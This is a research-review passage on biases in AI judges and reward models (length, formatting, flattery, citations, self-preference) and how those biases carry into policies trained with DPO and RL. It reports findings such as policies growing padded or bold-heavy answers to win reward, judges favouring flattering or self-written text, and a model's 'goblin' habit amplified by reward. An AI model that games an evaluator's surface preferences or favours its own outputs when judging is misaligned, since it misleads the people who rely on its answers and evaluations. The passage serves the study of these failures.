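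Random noise cannot produce a score below one half, because random flips at a rate below one half shrink a judge's lead over guessing without reversing it. Luck is also a poor explanation for the observed average, which is 4.4 percentage points below one half. If 50 judges guessed independently on only 100 pairs each, their average would fall within about 1.5 points of one half 95% of the time.

The filter kept pairs that ChatGPT had misjudged, but this alone does not explain why other judges made the same mistakes. If ChatGPT's mistakes had been random, judges that played no part in the filtering would not have tended to repeat them. The filter can, however, exaggerate a bias that judges share.

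The average shows the direction of the errors much better than their strength. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score about 0.20. A judge that chose the longer answer on 15% of pairs and guessed on the rest would score 0.456, and so would a judge that chose it on 68% of pairs and was right on all the others. The judges also differ, and 28% of them scored one half or higher.

On these pairs, a developer who kept only a judge's more confident verdicts would keep a larger share of wrong labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked each judge's verdicts by confidence and found that the more confident ones were, on average, less accurate. For the typed decision models in the previous section, by contrast, low confidence helped identify many errors.

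### Reading the judge's activations

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Mukherjee and Sitaram recorded the judge's activations just before it gave its verdict. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human label from these activations, without changing the judge.

They built two kinds of probe. A layer probe translates each layer's activations into the verdict the judge would give if it stopped there, then learns how much weight to give each layer, which takes 41 learned numbers for a judge with 40 layers. The layer probe was right on 75.8% of the adversarial pairs. An activation probe, which works from a compressed version of the activations, was right on 84.6%. Each probe was trained and tested on separate pairs from the same benchmark.

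The right answer in LLMBar is usually the shorter one, so the rule "prefer the shorter answer" scores 0.799 on this set without using the content of either answer. That is better than the layer probe and not far below the activation probe. A judge's activations carry information about length, so a probe could have learned this rule and little else.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested in two ways whether surface features explained the probe's result. First, they measured nine such features, including length, position and formatting, and removed from the activations whatever a regression could predict from them. A new probe trained on what remained reached 0.686. The same procedure with randomly shuffled labels gave 0.507, so the fitting method did not produce the result by itself. Second, they selected a subset of pairs balanced for length, on which the probe scored 0.684 and the judges' own verdicts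 scored 0.482. Under both controls, the probe kept slightly more than half of its original lead over guessing.

Removing nine features does not remove every shortcut. In the largest group of pairs, a weak model wrote most of the right answers and a stronger writer wrote the wrong ones. A probe could score well by recognising the weak model's style, even if the activations contained no information about which answer followed the instruction, and none of the controls rules this out.

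Results from other datasets make the concern more serious, because a probe that detected a general signal of which answer is better should carry over to them more easily. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 0.29 in accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2. When the researchers left each of eight benchmarks out of training in turn, the probe beat the judges' own verdicts on only one of them. A version trained on pooled datasets did gain 0.03 on data it had not seen.

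### Decoding, influence and use

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims rather than saying that the judge knows the right answer and gives the wrong one anyway. The first is that a probe can decode the human preference from the activations, which the experiments above support within their limits.

The second claim is that particular activations influence the verdict. To test it, the researchers edited activations in 41 of the judges as they ran. They ran a judge on a pair of answers, ran it again with the answers swapped, then copied the activations at one layer from one run into the other. The median depth at which this began to change the verdict was 58% of the way through the network. Other edits reduced known biases. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, cut position bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for heads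 chosen at random. Removing the part of the activations that encodes length changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

The third claim, that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict, remains unproven, because activations encode many facts about a text that don't affect what the model does next. Removing the length bias also left agreement with human labels unchanged. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, in which the judge works out the better answer but length overrides it, because agreement should then have risen when the bias was removed.

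### Where the probe stops helping

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on eight benchmarks. For each benchmark, they also calculated a surface-confound score, which is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two answers. A score near 0.5 means that length does not help predict the human label.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, averaged over orders | Layer probe | Activation probe |
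|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

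On JudgeBench, where length hardly predicts which answer is better, the probes do no better than the verdicts. On HH-RLHF, a large collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, they do slightly worse. Across the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between the surface-confound score and the layer probe's gain over single-order verdicts is 0.90. The benchmarks rank in the same order by gain over order-averaged verdicts.

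Some of this correlation is built in, because the length classifier and the probe both learn from the benchmark's labels. Wherever length predicts those labels, any probe that can detect length will improve. On RewardBench 2, length alone beats both probes. After the researchers removed the surface features there, the remaining activations predicted the label only 0.086 better than shuffled labels did, less than half the figure for LLMBar. The score is therefore a useful guide to where a probe with local labels will raise agreement, but a much weaker guide to how far the probe improves on the judge's assessment of quality.

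Mukherjee and Sitaram also tried two benchmarks in Indian languages on which the judge scores one answer at a time. They predicted that the probe would have no advantage, because a judge that sees only one answer can't be biased by which answer is longer or comes first, and they found none. This is weak support for their account, because neither method detected any preference. The judges' own correlations with the human scores were −0.006 and 0.013, and the probes' were no higher than 0.017.

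### Training on labels from the probe

If a probe corrects a judge's verdicts, its labels should train a better policy. Mukherjee and Sitaram took three sets of labels for the same preference pairs, from a judge, the layer probe and humans. They then used DPO to train small models on each set and measured the models' accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs.

| Pairs and judge | Size of trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
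|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 7B judge | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, 7B judge | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, 9B judge | 1.5B | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, 7B judge | 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

Probe labels close about 90% of the gap between verdict labels and human labels in the first row, and 63% in the second. The gains on RewardBench 2 are between one and three percentage points, and a repeat of the last experiment found no difference between probe and verdict labels.

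The large effect on LLMBar is hard to interpret because the comparison did not include labels made by always choosing the shorter answer. Those labels would agree with the human labels on about 80% of pairs, and a model trained on them might do as well as the one trained on probe labels. The experiment therefore shows that training on labels closer to the human ones produces a model that agrees more with human labels, but it does not show that the judge's activations provided any information beyond answer length. It also tested only how the trained models rank existing answers, not what answers they would write.

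The score of 0.463 in the first row for verdict labels does not prove that a biased judge trained a model to prefer worse answers. With only 80 test pairs, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.57, which includes 0.5. The same judge's labels were also close to random, matching human labels 53% of the time, and the 3B model trained on them scored well above one half.

### Surface cues when a judge scores one answer

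When judges score answers one at a time, they no longer compare lengths, but other surface cues remain. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked seven judges to rate single answers from 1 to 10 before and after adding a cue. Some cues left the answer unchanged, such as a label attributing it to GPT-4 or GPT-2, or a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Others were light edits, such as an inserted citation.

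Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues had little effect overall, and a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered its score from Llama-3.1-8B. The clearest exception was a closing statement that the response had been carefully revised, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by about 0.8 points. This cue is the most relevant to training, because a policy can easily learn to write such a sentence. A real poor review would be legitimate evidence about an answer, so part of the penalty for that cue may be reasonable.

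Xu and colleagues then estimated the direction in which each type of cue shifted the activations of three open-weight judges. For three of the unfavourable cue types, they added this shift while the judge read an unaltered answer, and its scores moved as if the cue were present. Subtracting the shift when the cue was present brought the scores back close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect.

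This is evidence for the second of the three claims, that certain activations influence the verdict, and it extends the finding about length and position to a wider set of cues. The shift is enough to change a score, but Xu and colleagues do not claim that the cue normally acts through it, so their study also leaves the question of use open.

The same directions helped predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used to fit it, the predictor ranked a randomly chosen affected case above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. The predictor transferred far better than the preference probe. But these benchmarks used the same types of cue as the fitting data, and a predictor that had learned to detect a note about reviewers would detect the same kind of note in every dataset.

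### Searching for biases that nobody listed

The tests above all begin with a feature that a researcher already suspects of biasing judges. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the search for others. Their method starts from seven known biases. A large language model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display one of them, while trying to keep its conclusion the same. The judge compares the answers and explains its choice. When it picks the wrong answer, the method prompts it to defend its reasoning further, and the teacher names any new bias it detects in the defence. To check a candidate bias, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench to display it. If the judge's error rate rises, the method adds the bias to the list and can use it in the next round.

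The search found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small judges, and rewrites based on these biases raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The new biases include preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat the source's exact words.

These counts probably overstate how many distinct biases there are. Lai and colleagues accept a candidate bias if errors rise at all, so some will pass by chance. The teacher is also much larger than the judges, and its rewrites may be more persuasive whatever bias they are meant to show. Testing neutral rewrites by the same teacher would help separate this general persuasiveness from the effect of each bias.

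Length also explains an uncertain share of the increase in errors. On RewardBench, the rewrites raised two judges' error rates by 21.5 and 20.0 points. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the increases were 3.0 and 1.4 points. They conclude that length is not the main cause because some increase remains, but about nine-tenths of the original increase disappeared. Cutting an answer short also removes its ending, so the test cannot show how much of that drop was due to length.

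The stronger evidence is JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 rewritten pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged in both answer orders and that people then checked. The rewritten answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so 20.4% of the time. The ten biases behind these rewrites came from a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, so searching a small model, which takes little compute, can find weaknesses that a much larger one shares, though Doubao's result shows that not every strong judge shares them.

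Lai and colleagues also used the rewrites for training. They applied DPO to two judges, once with an ordinary preference dataset and once with a version whose rejected answers displayed the discovered biases. The ordinary data raised Mistral-7B's error rate on RewardBench from 14.3% to 20.6%, whereas the altered data lowered it to 13.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 21.5% to 23.2% with the ordinary data and fell to 20.3% with the altered data. Training on pairs where the attractive answer loses can therefore offset some of the harm from ordinary preference data. Even with the altered data, however, both judges made more errors on safety questions than they had before DPO.

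### From adversarial pairs to ordinary training data

LLMBar's error rates do not apply to ordinary data, where appearance and quality conflict less often, or to every judge. In 2023, GPT-4 picked the better answer in well over half of these pairs, whereas the 50 open-weight judges include many small models, the smallest with 360 million parameters. The newest judges in the previous section marked padded answers down, so they may not share the preference for length seen on LLMBar.

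A bias toward better-looking answers can have little effect on a judge's overall agreement. Suppose 5% of the pairs in a dataset are like LLMBar's adversarial ones, and the judge is right on 45.6% of those and 89% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 87%, two points lower than if there were no such pairs.

Those few pairs matter disproportionately in training a reward model, because only they can teach it to distinguish quality from appearance. When the better answer also looks better, a correct label is consistent with rewarding either one. On pairs where the better answer looks worse, this judge's labels are wrong more often than right.

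Zeng and colleagues tested two reward models that other researchers had trained on ordinary preference data, one with labels from language models and the other with labels from people. The models scored 68% and 70% respectively on the natural pairs, but only 31.1% and 38.0% on the adversarial pairs. The filter may have widened this gap, because its ChatGPT judges came from the same project as the reward models. But both adversarial scores are far below 50%, so using human labels instead of AI labels was not enough to stop the reward model from favouring better-looking answers.

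## Length, formatting and flattery, from preference data to trained model

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, asked which features reward models favour and whether the training labels explain the preference. They studied five features common in language model text: length, structure (such as bullet points), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones.

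### Isolating a feature by rewriting

For each feature, the researchers built 100 counterfactual pairs. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote that version to have less of it. The researchers paired the two rewrites and left out the original answer, because rewriting always changes small things besides the feature, and these changes are more likely to cancel out when both answers are rewrites.

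Four reward models scored the answers, and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) picked winners. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority verdict served as the standard. Most of them were paid annotators, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge. They then calculated two figures for each feature:

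skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different versions

Rewriting a response often changes its quality too, so how often people choose the rewritten version is a better benchmark than 50%. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, which is close to 50% but well above people's 20.9%. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

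Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. This figure includes both directional bias and errors that favour neither side. On sycophancy, for example, the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, yet chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. The prompted judges, by contrast, were biased towards flattery, choosing the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

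Some of the disagreement also comes from the human verdicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among annotators by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. Three people choosing between the versions at random would average 75% on this measure, or 71% if they also called a tie a third of the time. The annotators averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, which is close to chance, so even an excellent model would disagree with many of the majority verdicts on those two features. People's overall skew is more trustworthy, because random votes would have put it near 50% and for length it was well below that.

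The rewrites also changed more than the target feature. In one published example, the longer answer about exercise mentions jogging, cycling and a daily duration, which the shorter answer lacks. In another, the vague answer is a series of short points with headings and the specific answer is continuous prose, so a model that chose the vague answer may have done so because of its structure.

### From biased labels to a biased reward model

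All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, which pools several preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe its labels as human, although this may not be true of the whole collection. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the labels favoured a structured answer over an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without 54.4% of the time.

The researchers also measured how the amount of each feature correlated with preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's verdicts and +0.36 with the reward models'. In the training data, structure and jargon correlated positively with the labels. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, the correlations with the training labels were close to those with people's verdicts on the rewritten pairs. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify slight imbalances in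 the data they are trained on.

This explanation fits jargon well, since the training labels slightly favoured it and the reward models tolerated it far more than people did. It fits vagueness poorly, because the labels matched people's preferences and so do not obviously explain why the reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than people did.

An experiment that changes the labels can test the causal link more directly. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. They removed every training example that contained bold text or lists, then added a small number of biased pairs. They made each pair by stripping the formatting from an answer, and always labelled the formatted version as better, without a person or model judging the pair. They tested each reward model on 200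 other pairs that differed only in formatting.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested alone | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, so the smallest dose of bold text may have had no effect. But the same dose of lists, at most about 100 pairs, raised the win rate for lists by 20 points. A dose of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs.

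The percentages make the reward model look more fragile than it is. Because the researchers had removed all other examples of the formatting, the list won in every training pair that contained one. The two answers in each added pair were also otherwise identical, so only the formatting could explain the label. In an ordinary dataset, pairs in which the formatted answer loses would counteract some of this effect. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the reward gap. A model that gives every list a tiny bonus would choose the list version in 100% of these pairs, although the bonus would rarely outweigh a real difference in quality.

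A prompted judge can produce pairs like these without anyone planting them. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo answers that differed only in formatting, it chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with lists 75.75%. They found weaker formatting preferences in UltraFeedback than in another dataset with GPT-4 labels. They suggest this is because GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's answers on four named qualities, such as truthfulness, instead of giving one overall verdict.

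### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

If the training labels create the bias, different labels should be able to reduce it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this with counterfactual data augmentation. They found training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The new pair kept the original label, so it needed no new human judgement. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, and for the structure and jargon features they mixed in some ordinary examples. Lai and colleagues similarly inserted discovered biases into rejected answers.

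Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The gains were uneven, as the changes for each feature show, in percentage points:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
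| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The training reduced all five skews, but the reward models had not started out more biased than people on sycophancy or structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slight rise in miscalibration on those two features to overcorrection. The response with the feature always loses in the added pairs, so they can't teach a model when a list helps the reader. A developer who uses this method has to know first that people dislike the feature, or at least favour it less than the model does.

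The corrections did little harm to the reward models' general ability. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed when the researchers corrected one feature at a time, and fell by about 0.9% when they corrected length, jargon and vagueness together. The combined correction reduced the skew towards jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to people's 20.9%. However, RewardBench is a coarse test, and the researchers did not train a policy with the corrected reward models.

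Zhang and colleagues changed the reward model rather than the data. Their model produces two scores, and training fits the sum of the two to the labels. An extra term in the loss penalises correlation between the first score and the number of bold words or list items, and rewards that correlation in the second. The first score should then measure quality alone, and the developer discards the second. On unfiltered data, an ordinary reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. The two-score model reduced these figures to 50.5% and 53.0%, with little or no drop in accuracy on most parts of RewardBench. Deleting all pairs that contained the formatting gave similar figures but removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on the harder chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

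A win rate of 50% is the right target only if people are indifferent to the formatting. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, annotators chose the structured answer about nine times in ten, so a reward model with no preference for structure would often disagree with people on pairs like those.

### When people share the preference

A study of citations shows how much the assessment of an AI judge can depend on which people it is compared with. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers to scientific questions in which both answers cite sources. In the SciArena dataset, 102 researchers had judged 12,249 pairs. In ResearchQA, 31 annotators who had doctorates or were working towards them had judged 169 pairs. Four models prompted to act as judges compared the same pairs, seeing each in both orders. Three were general-purpose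 models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, had been trained specifically for judging.

For people and for each judge, Hou and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the winner from differences between the answers, including length, content and the number and diversity of citations. They measure diversity by entropy:

diversity = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a given source. Four citations to four different sources give a diversity of 2, and four citations to the same source give 0. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

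| Feature | People, SciArena | Three general judges, SciArena | People, ResearchQA | Three general judges, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +11.7 | +4.4 to +8.8 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 to +1.4 | −6.5 | −0.7 to +1.5 |
| Length | −1.2 | +9.4 to +11.1 | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2 |

On SciArena, the judges preferred diverse citations three or four times as strongly as people did, and they favoured long answers, which people did not. On ResearchQA, people preferred both more strongly than the judges did. The judges' preferences differed fairly little between the datasets, while people's differed a great deal. A developer who had only SciArena would conclude that the judges overvalue length and diverse citations, but might conclude the opposite from ResearchQA alone.

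The ResearchQA figures for people are imprecise because the sample is small. The 95% interval for diversity runs from 5.3 to 18.0, which includes most of the judges' estimates. The datasets also differ in their annotators, questions and answers, and all the answers in ResearchQA came from the same two models.

Noise in people's votes doesn't alone explain the gap on SciArena. Random flips shrink every effect, so they could make people's preferences look weaker than they are, but about a third of the votes would have to be wrong to reduce an effect of 5 to 7 points to 1.8. The same noise would also have shrunk people's dislike of many citations, yet that dislike is stronger than the corresponding effect in any of the three general judges.

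Calling a preference an AI error thus requires a human baseline for the same pairs, and that baseline may not apply to other annotators or answers. Agreement with people does not prove quality either. A varied list of sources helps a reader only if the sources support the claims, and the annotators could open the sources but the judges could not. On ResearchQA, people marked answers down by 10.1 points per standard deviation of mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list. None of the judges showed a clear effect of this kind.

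When Hou and colleagues corrupted the reference lists, wrong publication years and scrambled titles lowered an answer's chance of winning by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Giving each title another source's web address lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. Every judge penalised random past years more than future years, even though a future publication date is impossible. This is hard to explain if the judges were checking whether citations were valid.

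Individual judges also differed. Skywork-Critic had no preference for length on SciArena but penalised answers with many citations by 12.8 points. Asking the judges to ignore length left at least 97% of their verdicts unchanged. All the effects in the table are correlations, so some other property of the answers may be responsible for them.

### What DPO does to length, bold text and paragraphs

Researchers can test whether a reward model's biases reach the policy by counting the relevant features in the policy's answers before and after training. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did this for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the winner and loser for DPO. No person or prompted judge labelled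 the answers at this stage.

The researchers also tried to remove biases from the reward model without retraining it. They targeted five features: length in characters, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold markers. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they measured how each neuron's activation correlated with the amount of each feature, and selected the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. When the reward model later scored an answer, they replaced these neurons' activations with their median values over the 500 examples. The neurons that track length most closely then have the same activations for a short answer as for a long one, so they can't directly favour either.

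They tested this on two reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (about 7 billion). The intervention replaced 1.7% of GRM's neurons and 0.085% of FsfairX's. For comparison, they also tried a length penalty that subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character. The table gives the average counts in Gemma 2's answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Source of the labels for DPO | Characters | Bold markers | Paragraph breaks |
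|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,323 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| GRM | 1,538 | 21.2 | 8.6 |
| GRM with the intervention | 1,511 | 20.1 | 7.9 |
| GRM with a length penalty | 1,194 | 18.3 | 7.6 |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| FsfairX with the intervention | 1,611 | 18.4 | 7.9 |
| FsfairX with a length penalty | 1,346 | 15.3 | 6.7 |

DPO with GRM's labels made answers 16% longer and increased the number of bold markers by 43%. The extra length accounts for only part of that increase, because bold markers per 1,000 characters also rose, from 11.2 to 13.8. With FsfairX, they rose only to 11.6, so most of the extra bold text came with the extra length. Paragraph breaks per 1,000 characters fell with both reward models, so this measure gives no sign that training favoured shorter paragraphs.

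With GRM, the intervention reversed nearly all of the growth in paragraph breaks, but only about an eighth of the growth in length and a sixth of the growth in bold markers. It had almost no effect with FsfairX, because the labels still favoured the longer answer about as often, in 63.4% of pairs compared with 63.2% before. With GRM, that share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that they replaced too few of FsfairX's neurons.

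The length penalty had a much larger effect and is the experiment's best evidence that the labels influence length. With the same prompts, candidate answers and training method, changing the labels made the answers 344 characters shorter with GRM and 266 shorter with FsfairX. With GRM, the answers ended up shorter than before DPO, so the penalty probably removed useful detail along with padding.

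How often the labels favour the longer answer is nevertheless a poor guide to how much the policy's answers will grow. Shinoda and colleagues also used labels from INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that chose the longer answer only 50.8% of the time. The policy trained on those labels wrote the longest answers, at 1,669 characters. Perhaps the difference in length was greater in pairs where the longer answer won than in pairs where it lost, but the researchers did not test this. They also note that answers commonly grow longer under DPO, so some of the growth may come from the training method.

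The intervention's effect on the quality of answers is less certain. They also trained Llama-3-8B on GRM's labels and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with reference answers. The intervention raised the raw win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, and the win rate corrected for length from 37.5% to 41.9%. The length penalty lowered the raw rate to 40.2% and raised the corrected rate to 44.5%. GPT-4 Turbo chose bold text 89.5% of the time in the formatting experiment, so correcting for length does not make it a neutral evaluator.

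### Labelling new answers round after round

In these DPO experiments, the reward model labelled one fixed set of answers. Developers can also train in rounds, with the updated policy writing new answers each time. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches, using a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. They trained one policy on all 60,000 prompts at once and another on 20,000 in each of three rounds.

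After its first round, the second policy already used about as much formatting as the first did after training on all the prompts, and by the end it used considerably more. Seeing more pairs therefore cannot explain the difference. The source of the answers changed between rounds, and the researchers also updated the reference policy each time. The KL penalty then restrained each round only relative to the previous one, so the exponential amplification described earlier could repeat from a new starting point. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that likewise scores new outputs during training, also produced more formatting bias than a single DPO run.

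When a policy is its own judge, the same model writes the answers and labels them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B this way. They first trained it to imitate example answers. They then prompted it to score its own answers, turned the scores into preference pairs for DPO, and repeated these steps with the updated model. Both its answers and its judgements improved, and the final model outperformed Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. That benchmark also uses a model as the judge, so a preference for length or formatting that both judges share could inflate the gain.

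Later work treated length as a known problem of repeated training. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports three rounds of training in which a separate reward model labelled the policy's answers. Without a length penalty, the answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round. The raw win rate rose quickly, but the length-corrected win rate was only 12%. Adding a penalty prevented most of the growth in length. The experiment shows that answers can grow rapidly even when the policy does not judge itself.

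Results with prompted judges are less dramatic. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) includes a comparison in which a prompted language model labels the answers in each round. With a version of Llama 3 8B as the starting model, the length-corrected win rate was 20.3% after the first round, 21.8% after the second and 16.9% after the third. The raw win rates were 21.3%, 22.4% and 19.8%. The corrected rate fell more than the raw rate in the last round, as would happen if the answers were growing longer, but both fell, so length explains at most part of the decline. Every round used the same prompts, and the paper suggests that new ones might have helped.

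One response is to train the judge as well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, a successor to self-rewarding training. Meta-Rewarding has the model also evaluate its own judgements, out of concern that a policy will learn to exploit a judge that never improves. It also includes a separate measure against length bias, so its developers did not rely on a better-trained judge alone to remove that bias.

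### A verbal habit in a released model

Developers rarely publish enough about their training to trace a habit of a released model back to its reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in answers to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

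OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI does not specify whether this reward came from a prompted judge or a trained reward model. The comparison is also weaker than one with counterfactual pairs, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways, and the personality's instructions explicitly called for playful language.

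A goblin metaphor may therefore have been reasonable under the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to answers where nobody had asked for playfulness. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet as training went on, creature words became more frequent by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. It also found many examples of these words in the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some of that data comes from earlier models' outputs, so a habit that a reward has strengthened in one model can pass to the next without further reward.

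OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the habit disappeared, so the evidence that the reward caused it comes from the timing, the audit and the habit's spread during training. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 used creature words less often. That drop shows the effect of removing the personality's prompt, because GPT-5.4 had already been trained. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

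## Judges that prefer text like their own

An AI judge sometimes compares its own answer, or one from a closely related model, with an answer from elsewhere. If it usually chooses its own or the related model's answers, those answers may be better, the judge may recognise the text, or the wording may be familiar to it. Choosing an answer because it is better produces good training labels, but choosing it because it is recognised or familiar biases the labels toward text like the judge's own.

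### Training a judge to recognise its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested the role of recognition in self-preference. By "recognition" they mean only that a model picks out its own text more often than chance. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary was better, and another asked which one the model had written. The self-preference score is the probability that the model gave to its own summary under the first prompt, and the self-recognition score is the same probability under the second. Both scores are averaged over the two orders in which the summaries can appear.

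GPT-4 correctly distinguished its own summaries from others' 73.5% of the time, whereas Llama 2 could tell its summaries from people's but not from those of the GPT models. When two models judged the same pairs of summaries, one written by each, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1. If both had applied the same standard, the scores would have summed to exactly 1, so quality alone can't explain the excess.

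The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both exceeded 90% accuracy. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly in line with self-recognition, even when the training articles came from one dataset and the test articles from the other. Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models, so better writing does not explain this link.

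As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, to answer at random, or always to answer "1". These copies showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. The researchers take this as evidence that the link is not a side effect of recognition training. But it also means that recognition and preference change together when training targets neither, as they would if both depended on a cue such as length. Position bias is another possible cause. A model that always picks the same position scores 0.5 on both measures, and before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 switched to the other summary 58% of the time when their order was reversed. Training that weakens this bias could move both scores away from 0.5.

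### Familiar wording

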